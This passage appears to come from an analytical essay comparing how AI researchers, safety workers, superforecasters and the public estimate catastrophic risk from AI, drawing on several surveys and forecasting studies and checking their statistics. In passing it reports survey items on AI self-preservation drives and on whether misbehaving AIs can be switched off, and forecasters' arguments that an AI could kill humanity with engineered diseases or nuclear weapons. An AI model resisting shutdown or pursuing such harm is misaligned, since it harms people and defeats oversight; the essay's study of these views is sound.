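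Neither age nor education predicted any of the importance ratings in Jakesch and colleagues' study. Age also cannot explain why researchers in the survey by Dreksler and colleagues were less willing than the public to grant computing rights. The researchers were younger (68% were 35 or younger, compared with 32% of the public), but among the public, older people were less willing to grant these rights. A public sample as young as the researchers would therefore probably have differed from them even more.

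Differences in sex and AI use could explain more of the disagreement between researchers and the public about whether to build AI systems that feel. Among the public, women were generally more opposed than men, and frequent users of tools such as ChatGPT were more in favour. Among the researchers, 85% were men, and 54% used such tools at least daily, compared with 19% of the public. Dreksler and colleagues analysed the two groups separately, so they did not estimate how much of the gap these traits explain.

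Experts are also further to the left politically than the public, though people mention this less often than differences in age or sex. Of the practitioners Jakesch and colleagues surveyed, 52% called themselves liberal, compared with 26% of the US sample, and this political difference accounted for about 27% of the gap in how the two groups valued fairness. About 70% of the researchers Dreksler and colleagues surveyed placed themselves left of centre, compared with 44% of the public.

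Political views might also explain some of the researchers' distrust of the US military, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this in their comparison with the public. Nationality is another possibility, because many of the researchers were not American. However, where the researchers had studied explains little of their gap with the public on competition with China. Those who had taken their first degree in the United States gave an average rating of 1.90, compared with 1.77 for all researchers and 2.52 for the public.

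## Differences among AI researchers by training, time in the field and thought given to risk

AI researchers differ from the public in age, sex, politics and income as well as in training, so a difference in opinion between the two groups is weak evidence about the effect of training. Comparing researchers with one another avoids part of this problem. They all have technical training, but they differ in how long they have worked in the field and how much they have thought about catastrophic risk.

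The fullest comparisons come from the 2023 survey of 2,778 AI authors by Grace and colleagues, published in a journal in October 2025. They asked nearly all respondents about catastrophe in two ways. First, they asked respondents to suppose that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" (such as rapid growth in human flourishing) to "extremely bad" (such as human extinction). Near the end of the survey, they asked directly about extinction or permanent disempowerment, giving each respondent one of three versions of the question.

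### Time in the field

Grace and colleagues found that neither time in the field nor number of citations had a significant effect on when researchers expected human-level machines. But each of these comparisons rests on only about 200 people, so it could easily miss a difference of a few years between the forecasts of newcomers and veterans. Their comparison of about 1,600 researchers by where they took their first degree found that those who had studied in Asia expected human-level machines 11 years earlier than the rest.

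The journal version also breaks down answers about risk by seniority. The table shows the share of each group that gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes.

| Group | Share |
| --- | --- |
| All participants | 57.8% |
| 5 or more years in current field | 54.4% |
| 10 or more years | 51.4% |
| 20 or more years | 48.0% |
| Started PhD by 2018 | 58.8% |
| Started PhD by 2003 | 54.7% |
| 100 or more citations | 62.3% |
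| 10,000 or more citations | 56.3% |

Grace and colleagues conclude that seniority had little effect. That is fair for citations and for the year a researcher started a PhD, but the share who gave at least 5% falls steadily with time in the field. The overlap between the three rows about time hides part of the gap, because someone with 25 years' experience counts in all of them. The median researcher had spent five years in the field, so about half the sample belongs in the first of those rows. If 54.4% of that half gave at least 5%, compared with 57.8% of the whole sample, the share among newcomers must be about 2 × 57.8 − 54.4, or 61%, which is 13 points above the figure for people with 20 years or more.

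The gap may still be due to chance. If the 20-year group had 40 people in it, its margin of error would be about 15 percentage points. Even a real gap would not show that experience makes people less worried, because those who entered AI in 2003 may have differed from today's newcomers from the start.

Answers to the direct question about extinction varied more with where researchers had studied. The median was 10% among those who took their first degree in Asia and 5% among those who took it in North America and Europe. Academics and people in industry both had a median of 5%. Women generally expected less extreme outcomes than men, both good and bad.

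Technical training does not seem to make people less worried about AI than its ordinary users. In a July 2023 poll of US voters that Grace and colleagues cite, the third who had tried AI were generally less concerned than the rest. The AI researchers in Grace and colleagues' own survey were about as concerned as the voters who had never tried it.

### Thought given to risk

In the 2023 survey, researchers who had thought hard about AI risk were slightly more worried than those who had not. The opposite would be expected if worry came from misunderstanding AI, as many researchers believe. In the same survey, 55% said that people's concerns about future risks were due "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" to misunderstandings of AI research.

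Respondents had five options when asked how much they had thought about smarter-than-human machines. Katja Grace, who led the research, lists them with examples in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on common objections to the survey. "Very little" meant that a person could not remember thinking about the topic, and "a little" that it had come up in conversation a few times. "A lot" meant having thought enough to have one's own views, and "a great deal" that it had been a particular interest. About 10% chose "a great deal".

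On the direct question about extinction, the median was 9% among researchers who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal", and 5% among those who had thought "a little" or "very little". The gap may exaggerate the difference between the groups, because medians can jump when most people give round numbers. For example, if 52 of 100 researchers answer 5% and 48 answer 10%, the median is 5%. If 48 answer 5% and 52 answer 10%, the median is 10%, although only four more people chose the higher number.

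The difference between the two groups is also small compared with the disagreement among researchers in general. For the broadest version of the question, the preprint by Grace and colleagues reports an interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of answers) of 19 percentage points.

The comparison measures engagement with risk arguments only through people's own reports, and it cannot show whether engagement or concern came first. The survey team notes that people may think a lot about AI's impacts because they are already concerned.

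### A contradiction in the published tables

One table in the survey paper suggests that thought given to risk has a much larger effect, but its figures cannot all be right. It reports how many researchers in each of two groups gave more than a 10% chance to extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. A second table gives the medians for the same question and groups.

| | Had thought little (621 people) | Had thought a lot (1,113 people) |
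| --- | --- | --- |
| More than 10% on extremely good outcomes | 68% | 41% |
| More than 10% on extremely bad outcomes | 34% | 71% |
| Median for extremely good outcomes | 10% | 15% |
| Median for extremely bad outcomes | 5% | 5% |

If 71% of the people who had thought a lot gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, the median must be above 10%, so it cannot be 5%. The figures for good outcomes conflict too. The median cannot be 15% if only 41% gave them more than a 10% chance, and it cannot be 10% if 68% did.

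The 71% also conflicts with the result for the whole sample, where 38% of 2,704 people, or about 1,020, gave extremely bad outcomes *at least* a 10% chance. According to the first table, about 1,000 of these would be people who had thought a lot (790) or a little (211). That leaves about 20 of the roughly 970 people who had thought a moderate amount, or 2%. Such a low rate is not believable when the rate is 34% among those who had thought little and 71% among those who had thought a lot.

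The most likely explanation is that the 41% and the 71% were swapped, and that "more than 10%" should read "at least 10%". With those two changes, all four medians fit. So does the overall figure, because 41% of 1,113 people and 34% of 621 make 667 out of 1,734, or 38%. The middle group comes out at about 37%, between the other two. This is an inference from the published numbers, which anyone can check against the team's anonymised data online.

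The journal version repeats both tables from the preprint unchanged. Its discussion section cites the results as evidence that people who had thought more about AI risks gave higher chances to extremely bad outcomes. The medians are the reliable figures. They are 5% in both groups for extremely bad outcomes, and 9% against 5% on the direct question. The 71% and 41% are not reliable enough to quote as they stand.

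If the two figures were swapped, researchers who had thought a lot would take extreme outcomes of both kinds a little more seriously. They would be more likely to put at least a 10% chance on extremely bad outcomes (41%, compared with 34%) and perhaps also on extremely good ones (71%, compared with 68%), though the 3-point gap could be chance.

### Familiarity with safety concepts

People find it hard to judge how much they have thought about a subject. Field asked 111 experts the more specific question of how well they knew four concepts from AI safety research. The experts also rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field drew the statements from 42 interviews with AI experts, using the language model Claude to pick out the main objections to AI safety.

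People who knew more about instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with different goals tend to share sub-goals, were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks are "generally overstated". The correlation was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. With 111 respondents, the true figure could be anywhere from about −0.40 to −0.05. Field also tested many pairs of concepts and beliefs, so some weak correlations would appear by chance.

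Among those who knew "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than people) well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always just turn AIs off if they behave badly, compared with 41% of the others. The first group had only about 26 people, four of whom agreed, but a gap this large is still unlikely to be due to chance. Among those familiar with instrumental convergence, 29% thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41% of the rest, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

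The 21% in the abstract of Field's paper is the share who knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, not the share who had heard of it.

The differences between professions are larger than the correlations. The table shows average agreement. In it, AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
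| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

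Every average in the safety column is a multiple of 1/7 (1.57 is 11/7, for example), so the column evidently describes seven people. They clearly disagreed with the academics about whether risks are overstated, but seven people are too few to tell us much about safety researchers in general.

These few people could also produce the whole correlation of −0.23. Safety researchers were about 9% of the sample, and their agreement that risks are overstated was about 1.7 points lower than everyone else's. The standard deviation of agreement was 1.19. If their familiarity with instrumental convergence was 2.4 points higher on Field's scale from 0 to 4, and the standard deviation of familiarity was about 1.3, the gap between the two groups alone would create a correlation of 0.09 × 0.91 × 2.4 × (−1.7) / (1.3 × 1.19), or about −0.22, even if familiarity made no difference among the other researchers.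 The two assumed figures are guesses, but plausible ones, since most academics hardly knew the term. Recalculating the correlation without the safety researchers would test this.

### Two clusters of belief

Field argues that the experts fall into two camps. One sees AI as a controllable tool and thinks that risks are overstated, that future AIs will have no goals of their own and that people can switch off an AI that misbehaves. The other sees AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives such as self-preservation, and wants researchers to take catastrophic risk seriously. Experts who agreed with one of a camp's views tended to agree with its others. Those who wanted AGI soon gave an average of 3.4 to the statement that people can switch off a misbehaving AI, while those who never wanted AGI gave 1.8.

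Correlated answers do not prove that there are two camps, because the same beliefs would correlate in the same way if researchers were spread evenly from relaxed to alarmed. Distinguishing between these possibilities would require something like the latent class analysis that Rafe and colleagues applied to the American public.

In the sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth of respondents must therefore have agreed with both statements. It is reasonable to hold both views, since someone can think a danger is exaggerated and still want researchers to work on it.

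### A short reading

Field also tested whether reading about AI risk changes experts' minds. Each respondent read one of four passages, chosen at random:

- an excerpt on AI alignment by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher and textbook author
- part of Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a warning about several technologies
- part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid scenario set in the near future
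- a WIRED article about preventing misuse of AI, which mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk and served as the control

Respondents rated the nine statements before and after reading. Their answers moved slightly towards concern, but too little for Field to conclude that the readings had any effect. They found Russell's passage the most convincing of the four.

Field suggests that experts hold settled worldviews that are hard to shift, but the test was too small to show that. Only 87 people reached the last third of the survey, or about 22 for each passage. With groups that small, average agreement that risks are overstated could differ by 0.7 points between two passages by chance alone. Comparing each person's answers before and after is more sensitive, but people who have just rated a statement may repeat their answer to look consistent. Reading an excerpt for less than five minutes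 is also very little exposure to the arguments compared with the years that some safety researchers have spent on them.

### People who work on existential risk

People who work on existential risk professionally give much higher estimates. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leaders in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median answer was 25% and the mean was 34%. Nine of them put it at 70% or more.

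The 25% is not directly comparable with the 5% and 9% from the survey of AI authors. The summit question covered extinction or disempowerment from any cause, including nuclear war and pandemics, although AI was the attendees' main subject. It also did not define "disempowerment". One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad.

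The attendees came because they already thought the risk was serious, as the organisers acknowledge. The survey therefore cannot show that years of work on AI safety made them more worried.

The attendees disagreed widely, even though they had engaged with risk arguments for a long time and had read most of the same ones. The middle half of their answers ran from 14% to 50%, a range of 36 points, nearly twice that of the AI authors, and individual answers ran from 5% to 95%. Part of the extra spread arises because the AI authors' answers cluster near zero, where there is less room to differ. Attendees who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was weak (−0.25).

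### Researchers' estimates since 2016

Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers nearly identical questions in 2016, 2022 and 2023. If years of exposure to the debate made researchers more worried, their estimates of the risk should have risen since the mid-2010s, when few people outside the field discussed the subject.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median chance of extremely good outcomes | 20% | 10% | 10% |
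| Median chance of extremely bad outcomes | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Want more priority for AI safety research | 49% | 68% | 70% |
| Year with a 50% chance of human-level machines | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |

Between 2016 and 2022, researchers became less hopeful and more of them wanted safety research, but the median chance they gave to disaster was 5% in both years. In a 2019 survey by Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, authors from two leading conferences answered a similar question, and their median was 2%.

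ChatGPT was released between the last two surveys, and researchers' expected date for human-level machines moved 13 years earlier, but their worry did not rise. The mean chance they gave to extremely bad long-run outcomes fell from 14% to 9%, and the share who put that chance at 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. Mean answers to the two versions of the direct question about extinction that were asked in both years hardly changed, going from 15.7% to 16.2% on one and from 20.5% to 19.4% on the other. Over roughly the same period, the share of Americans who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI rose by 14 percentage points.

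The change in the sample probably doesn't explain these results. The team invited authors from two conferences in 2022 and from six conferences and journals in 2023, but authors from the original two gave answers much like everyone else's. But the team surveyed different people each time, so stable totals could hide many changes of mind in both directions.

Researchers were also divided in other surveys. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of 327 language-technology researchers in which 36% thought it plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. In a 2023 survey of 216 computer science professors, 72% were optimistic about where AI would end up and 17% were pessimistic.

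The team ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 AI Impacts still described those results as "coming soon". The newest figures in the journal version are from October 2023, before most of the AI systems now in use were released, so researchers' current views may be quite different.

### A 5% chance and a 3% worry

The median of 5% is compatible with the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, in which only about 3% of AI researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry, because the two figures measure different things. A researcher who thinks AI has a 5% chance of causing human extinction and a 95% chance of filling the next election with fake videos may well name the videos as her greatest worry. If 100 researchers all gave those estimates and named the videos, their median for extinction would be 5%, though none of them had named it as their greatest worry.

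One could object that anyone who believes in a 5% chance of extinction should worry about it more than anything else. With about 8 billion people alive, that chance amounts to 400 million expected deaths, far more than fake videos are likely to cause. Researchers who worry more about fake videos either do not rank their worries by multiplying probability by harm, or do not fully believe their own estimate. The first is certainly common, as most people worry more about being late for work than about dying on the way there.

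Many researchers in the AI Impacts survey also evidently regard catastrophic risk as real and serious without treating it as the top priority. Grace and colleagues gave them a summary of Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI would give people exactly what they asked for and not what they wanted. Of the researchers, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. Yet they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems.

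### Objections to the survey

Critics of the AI Impacts survey suspect that people worried about AI were more likely to take part, which would inflate the estimates of risk. Katja Grace accepts that AI safety researchers probably did respond more readily, but argues that there were too few of them to matter. The invitation did not mention risk, and respondents received $50. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% finished the survey, so few can have quit when they reached the questions about extinction. AI Impacts also points out that people who had thought little about the subject gave the same median of 5%. These people are unlikely to have taken part because of strong fears about AI.

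These replies are good answers to the claim that activists produced the result, but they are weaker against a mild bias across the whole sample. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5%, and 42% gave less. If the first group was 1.4 times as likely to respond as the second (58 ÷ 42 ≈ 1.4), only about half of all the researchers contacted would give 5% or more. With any stronger bias, the median for everyone contacted would be below 5%. Nobody knows how the 85% who did not reply would have answered.

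The team used public information to compare random samples of people who replied and people who did not. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents, and authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average. Researchers in Asia were also less likely to reply, which would make the published estimates of the chance of extinction too low, because respondents who had studied there gave higher ones.

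In 2023, more than 2,600 people answered the direct question about extinction, which had three versions, each given to a random part of the sample. Some critics mistakenly believed that only a few people had answered. Their complaint has more force for 2022, when the two versions had 149 and 162 answers. Random assignment kept those small groups unbiased, but chance could have moved their results by several points.

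Another dispute is about what the 5% refers to. The direct question combines extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and AI Impacts concedes that it is unclear how much of the probability is for literal extinction. Some respondents wrote in other kinds of catastrophe. A headline saying that AI researchers see a 5% chance of human extinction therefore overstates their answers.

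Respondents may also write 5% when they mean something far smaller, because people find it hard to put numbers on rare events. In a study by Karger and colleagues, college graduates gave risk estimates nearly a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as being killed by lightning. AI Impacts replies that someone who means 0.0001% would more naturally write 0% or 1%. Many researchers also gave 10% or more, and it seems unlikely that all of those answers stood for tiny numbers.

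Grace adds that people who had thought more about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher numbers. She argues that if the 5% were a mistake, more thought should have lowered it. She cites the part of the preprint that contains the faulty table, though the medians support a weaker version of her claim. But if people think a lot about AI risk because they already fear it, their higher numbers are not evidence that more thought confirms the 5%.

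The wording of other questions had very large effects, as both Grace and colleagues and their critics accept. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but gave the same chance for every occupation only by 2116. Since occupations are made up of tasks, the two dates should be close together. Grace and colleagues take such gaps as a sign that even the average answer to a single question may not be an accurate guide.

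AI Impacts gives two reasons for collecting these guesses. First, people had often claimed that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk, and the survey shows that this is false, even if every forecast in it is wrong. Second, governments must act on some guess about the future, and the guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated ones of whoever is in charge. This second reason depends on whether knowing how to build AI makes someone better at predicting what it will do.

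## Probability forecasts by experts, skilled forecasters and the public

To partly test whether people who build AI are better at predicting what it will do, researchers can collect forecasts from different groups and wait to see who was right. The Forecasting Research Institute has run two large projects of this kind, a tournament in 2022 and a panel that began in June 2025.

Forecasting studies use more precise questions than most opinion polls. Participants estimate the probability that a defined event will happen by a given date, such as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. They also write down their reasons and may answer the same question again later, so researchers can see who changed their mind.

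Researchers can score probability forecasts once the outcome is known. One common rule counts an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, and the forecaster's penalty is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome. Suppose Ana gives rain tomorrow a 90% chance and Ben gives it 60%. If it rains, Ana's penalty is (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 and Ben's is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. If it stays dry, the penalties are 0.81 and 0.36, so Ana's is much larger because she was more confident of rain. Researchers can't score forecasts of human extinction in the same way, because nobody would be left to do so if it happened.

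### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, made up of 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Superforecasters are people who made accurate predictions in earlier forecasting tournaments. (Rose Hadshar's write-up of the AI results with the institute swaps these two numbers, probably by mistake, since 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions.) The organisers classed people as experts based on their publications and work history. Only about 30 of the experts specialised in AI, and the others specialised in subjects such as nuclear war.

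Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them online in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, and later in mixed teams. They typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). The organisers paid bonuses for accurate forecasts and for persuasive arguments.

The table shows the median forecasts for AI. "Catastrophe" means that AI kills more than 10% of humans within five years, and "extinction" includes the population falling below 5,000.

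| AI risk | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The experts' median probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. For extinction by 2030 it was 200 times as high, though both groups thought this extremely unlikely. The two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other risk in the tournament, but when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among different risks, both gave AI the largest share.

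They disagreed partly about whether advanced AI would arrive this century and partly about what it would do. Sceptics argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard, because millions of people live in remote places and humans would fight back. More worried participants answered that an AI could use engineered diseases, nuclear weapons or new technologies it invented, and might need to succeed only once.

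Much of the disagreement between the groups was about what advanced AI would do once it existed, because they still disagreed when they assumed it would arrive by the same date. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' figure was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times. When participants instead assumed a huge jump in economic growth by 2070, the experts gave 3% and the superforecasters 1%.

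### Months of debate

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of debate, although participants had a financial reason to share their best arguments. People who weighed the evidence methodically should have moved closer together. Karger and colleagues suggest that participants instead looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on distant questions, where nobody would soon prove them wrong. They cite as evidence that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. These people also overestimated how worried others were.

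Participants offered more ordinary explanations in the comments on the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. One said that a single forecast took about 90 minutes, and that teammates often took more than a week to reply, by which time the participant had forgotten their own reasoning. Another doubted that comment threads suited such complicated subjects and would have preferred calls. A better format might therefore have changed more minds.

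The experts who took part may not have been typical of their fields. About 42% had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which many people treat existential risk as a priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts also dropped out more often (51%) than the superforecasters (19%). The gap between the groups' forecasts could therefore come from who joined and who stayed, as well as from what they knew.

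A smaller project in 2023 had a similar result. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 22 people, some concerned about AI and some sceptical. The concerned group's median estimate of an AI existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. They looked for questions that would soon have answers and might settle their disagreement, but the answer to one of the best would narrow the 20-point gap by about 1 point. Neither side moved much towards the other. They were much closer on whether AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. The sceptics gave this a 30% chance and the concerned group 40%.

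### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute's second project, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), repeatedly surveys largely the same people to track the views of experts, superforecasters and the public month by month. At launch the panel had 339 experts: 119 in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry and 68 economists. It also had 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public.

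The public group consists largely of people who had been especially engaged in earlier studies. The institute weights their answers to match the national population, but weighting cannot correct for a greater interest in long surveys about the future.

Forecasts differed little between professions. Across the first three waves, in 2025, the institute made 408 comparisons between pairs of professions and found statistically significant differences in 32, or 7.8%, compared with the roughly 5% expected by chance. Individual experts disagreed much more. A quarter expected AI-discovered drugs to earn at least 50% of the sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040, while another quarter expected 10% or less.

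### Impact and timelines in 2026

In spring 2026, for wave 8, the institute repeated a question from summer 2025 about how important AI would be by 2040. The question used a scale devised by the writer Nate Silver, on which level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture, and level 10 a change comparable to the rise of humans. Participants divided 100% among the levels, and the institute calculated each person's expected level as the average weighted by these probabilities. The table, from the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), shows average expected levels among people who answered both times.

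| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Superforecasters' answers changed most and had almost caught up with the experts'. Average changes were small, and 74% of people stayed within one level of their first answer, but 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one.

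The scale measures the size of AI's effects, not whether they will be good, so an optimist and a pessimist could both choose level 10.

Superforecasters also expected AGI slightly sooner than experts did. The institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, most panel members would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that beats a professional at the 90th percentile on nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. Experts and superforecasters both gave a median probability of 80%. If this happened, experts gave a median date of 2050 and superforecasters 2047.

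Those dates leave out the 20% chance that it does not happen this century. The overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%. The experts' conditional forecast was 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so it reaches 62.5% in about 2057. This figure is rough because it combines medians from separate questions.

Another question used a benchmark from METR that measures the length of software tasks AI can complete, based on how long they take a human expert. The median expert expected AI to succeed at eight-hour tasks 80% of the time by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the public by 2037. The groups' median forecasts for the end of 2026 were between 3 and 3.5 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

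Groups that expected faster AI progress were not more pessimistic about its effects. Among superforecasters, 69.8% expected AI's impact on the United States over 20 years to be positive, compared with 57.5% of experts and 42.0% of the public. The expert figure is close to the 56% in Pew's 2024 survey, but only 17% of Pew's public sample was positive. Differences in wording and timing may explain some of the gap between the two public samples, but the gap also suggests that the panel's public sample is more enthusiastic about AI than the country as a whole.

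### Forecasts of major risks

In wave 9, from May to June 2026, the institute asked for forecasts of harm from AI. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave 62%, and the median member of the public 35%.

This reverses the usual pattern in polls, where the public is more worried than experts. One reason may be that the public expects AI to improve more slowly. In the first three waves, the public predicted less progress than the experts in 71% of comparisons and more in 21%. Many people who tell pollsters they are concerned may also be thinking of lost jobs or weaker friendships, which questions with a disaster threshold would not measure. In wave 8, about two-thirds of both experts and the public expected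 AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

Experts' forecasts of a global catastrophe depended heavily on how fast AI improves. The institute described a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave these chances that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period:

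| By | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The difference may partly reflect other features of a world with rapid progress, such as weaker regulation. Even the 10% is lower than the 12% that AI experts gave in the 2022 tournament without assuming rapid progress. The panel's experts are a broader group, including many economists and policy specialists, so the lower figure does not show that experts have become less worried.

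The same experts expected rapid AI progress to bring large benefits. In *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the institute's report on wave 10, the median expert forecast that US life expectancy in 2100 would be 95 years with rapid progress and 85 with slow progress. Many of them evidently expect faster progress to increase both the potential benefits and the risks.

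Precisely defined forecasting questions sometimes exclude events that seem relevant. Experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, but this did not count because the company had already released them.

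### Small probabilities and confusing questions

The tournament organisers also surveyed college graduates as a comparison group. They first asked 912 of them for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 2%. In the follow-up survey, people from the same sample saw ten examples of probabilities, from a coin landing tails (1 in 2) to a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), and gave their estimates in the form "1 in X". The median was then 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower.

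In a population of 8 billion, 2% amounts to 160 million expected deaths and 1 in 30 million to about 270. It is hard to say which figure the graduates believed, or whether they had one in mind. Percentages may push people towards whole numbers, and a list of very rare events may push them towards tiny probabilities. The organisers changed the format and added examples at the same time, so it is unclear which mattered more.

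An institute employee, commenting on the tournament's announcement, thought the effect was probably weaker for experts, who had already considered the subject, and for superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but a much weaker effect could still matter. If the new format lowered the experts' 3% estimate only a hundredfold, to 0.03%, it would be well below the superforecasters' 0.38%.

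Forecasting questions can also be too complicated. In the expert panel's first wave, participants read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress that ran to more than three pages. The institute asked them what percentage of panel members would, in 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of what had happened, but it reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030.

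The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, showed why an expert's probability for a scenario should differ from the share of the panel she expects to choose it. Suppose she thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it mistakenly if it does not. She should then expect 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or 36%, of the panel to choose "rapid". Some participants probably gave their own probability instead without noticing, as one superforecaster admitted doing.

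The institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panel members to choose "rapid". It defended the design by saying that researchers can score a prediction about the panel in 2030 even if people still disagree about whether progress was rapid. It also argued that the error had little effect on the report's main findings. That seems fair, but the 23% is still hard to interpret because nobody knows which question each person answered. titotal recommends asking for both the direct probability and a prediction that researchers can score.

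Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the problem, also objected to the scenarios. Even the slow one had household robots making coffee and loading dishwashers by 2030, so people who expected less progress had no scenario that matched their view.

### Near-term accuracy and long-term risk

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had answers. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute reports that experts and superforecasters did not differ significantly in accuracy. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have been at about the 3rd percentile of participants. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend.

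Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, experts by more. The median forecasts for how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024 were 0.60 million tonnes from experts and 0.32 million from superforecasters, and the actual amount was 0.01 million. In both fields, experts expected more change than superforecasters did.

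The correlations between forecasters' accuracy and their estimates of existential risk were all close to zero. With about 169 people, the margin of error on a correlation is roughly 0.15, so a weak link could exist, but a strong one is unlikely.

Near-term results can favour one side only if the sides predicted different things, and they often did not. The participants most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators. The Olympiad result is an exception, because experts gave it a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters gave it 2.3%. Someone who had trusted both groups equally should, on this result alone, put 8.6 / (8.6 + 2.3), or 79%, on the experts' view of AI progress. That is some reason to expect advanced AI sooner, but experts and superforecasters still disagreed about the danger when they assumed that such AI would arrive.

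Another possible guide to accuracy is how well people predict one another's forecasts. For dates after 2030, the organisers rewarded participants for doing this correctly, a method called reciprocal scoring. Those who did it best gave lower estimates of extinction from AI by 2100: 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, a group of only five. Hadshar warns that nobody has shown that this skill predicts long-range accuracy. Superforecasters also know one another's views well because they are a small community, which may explain their higher scores.

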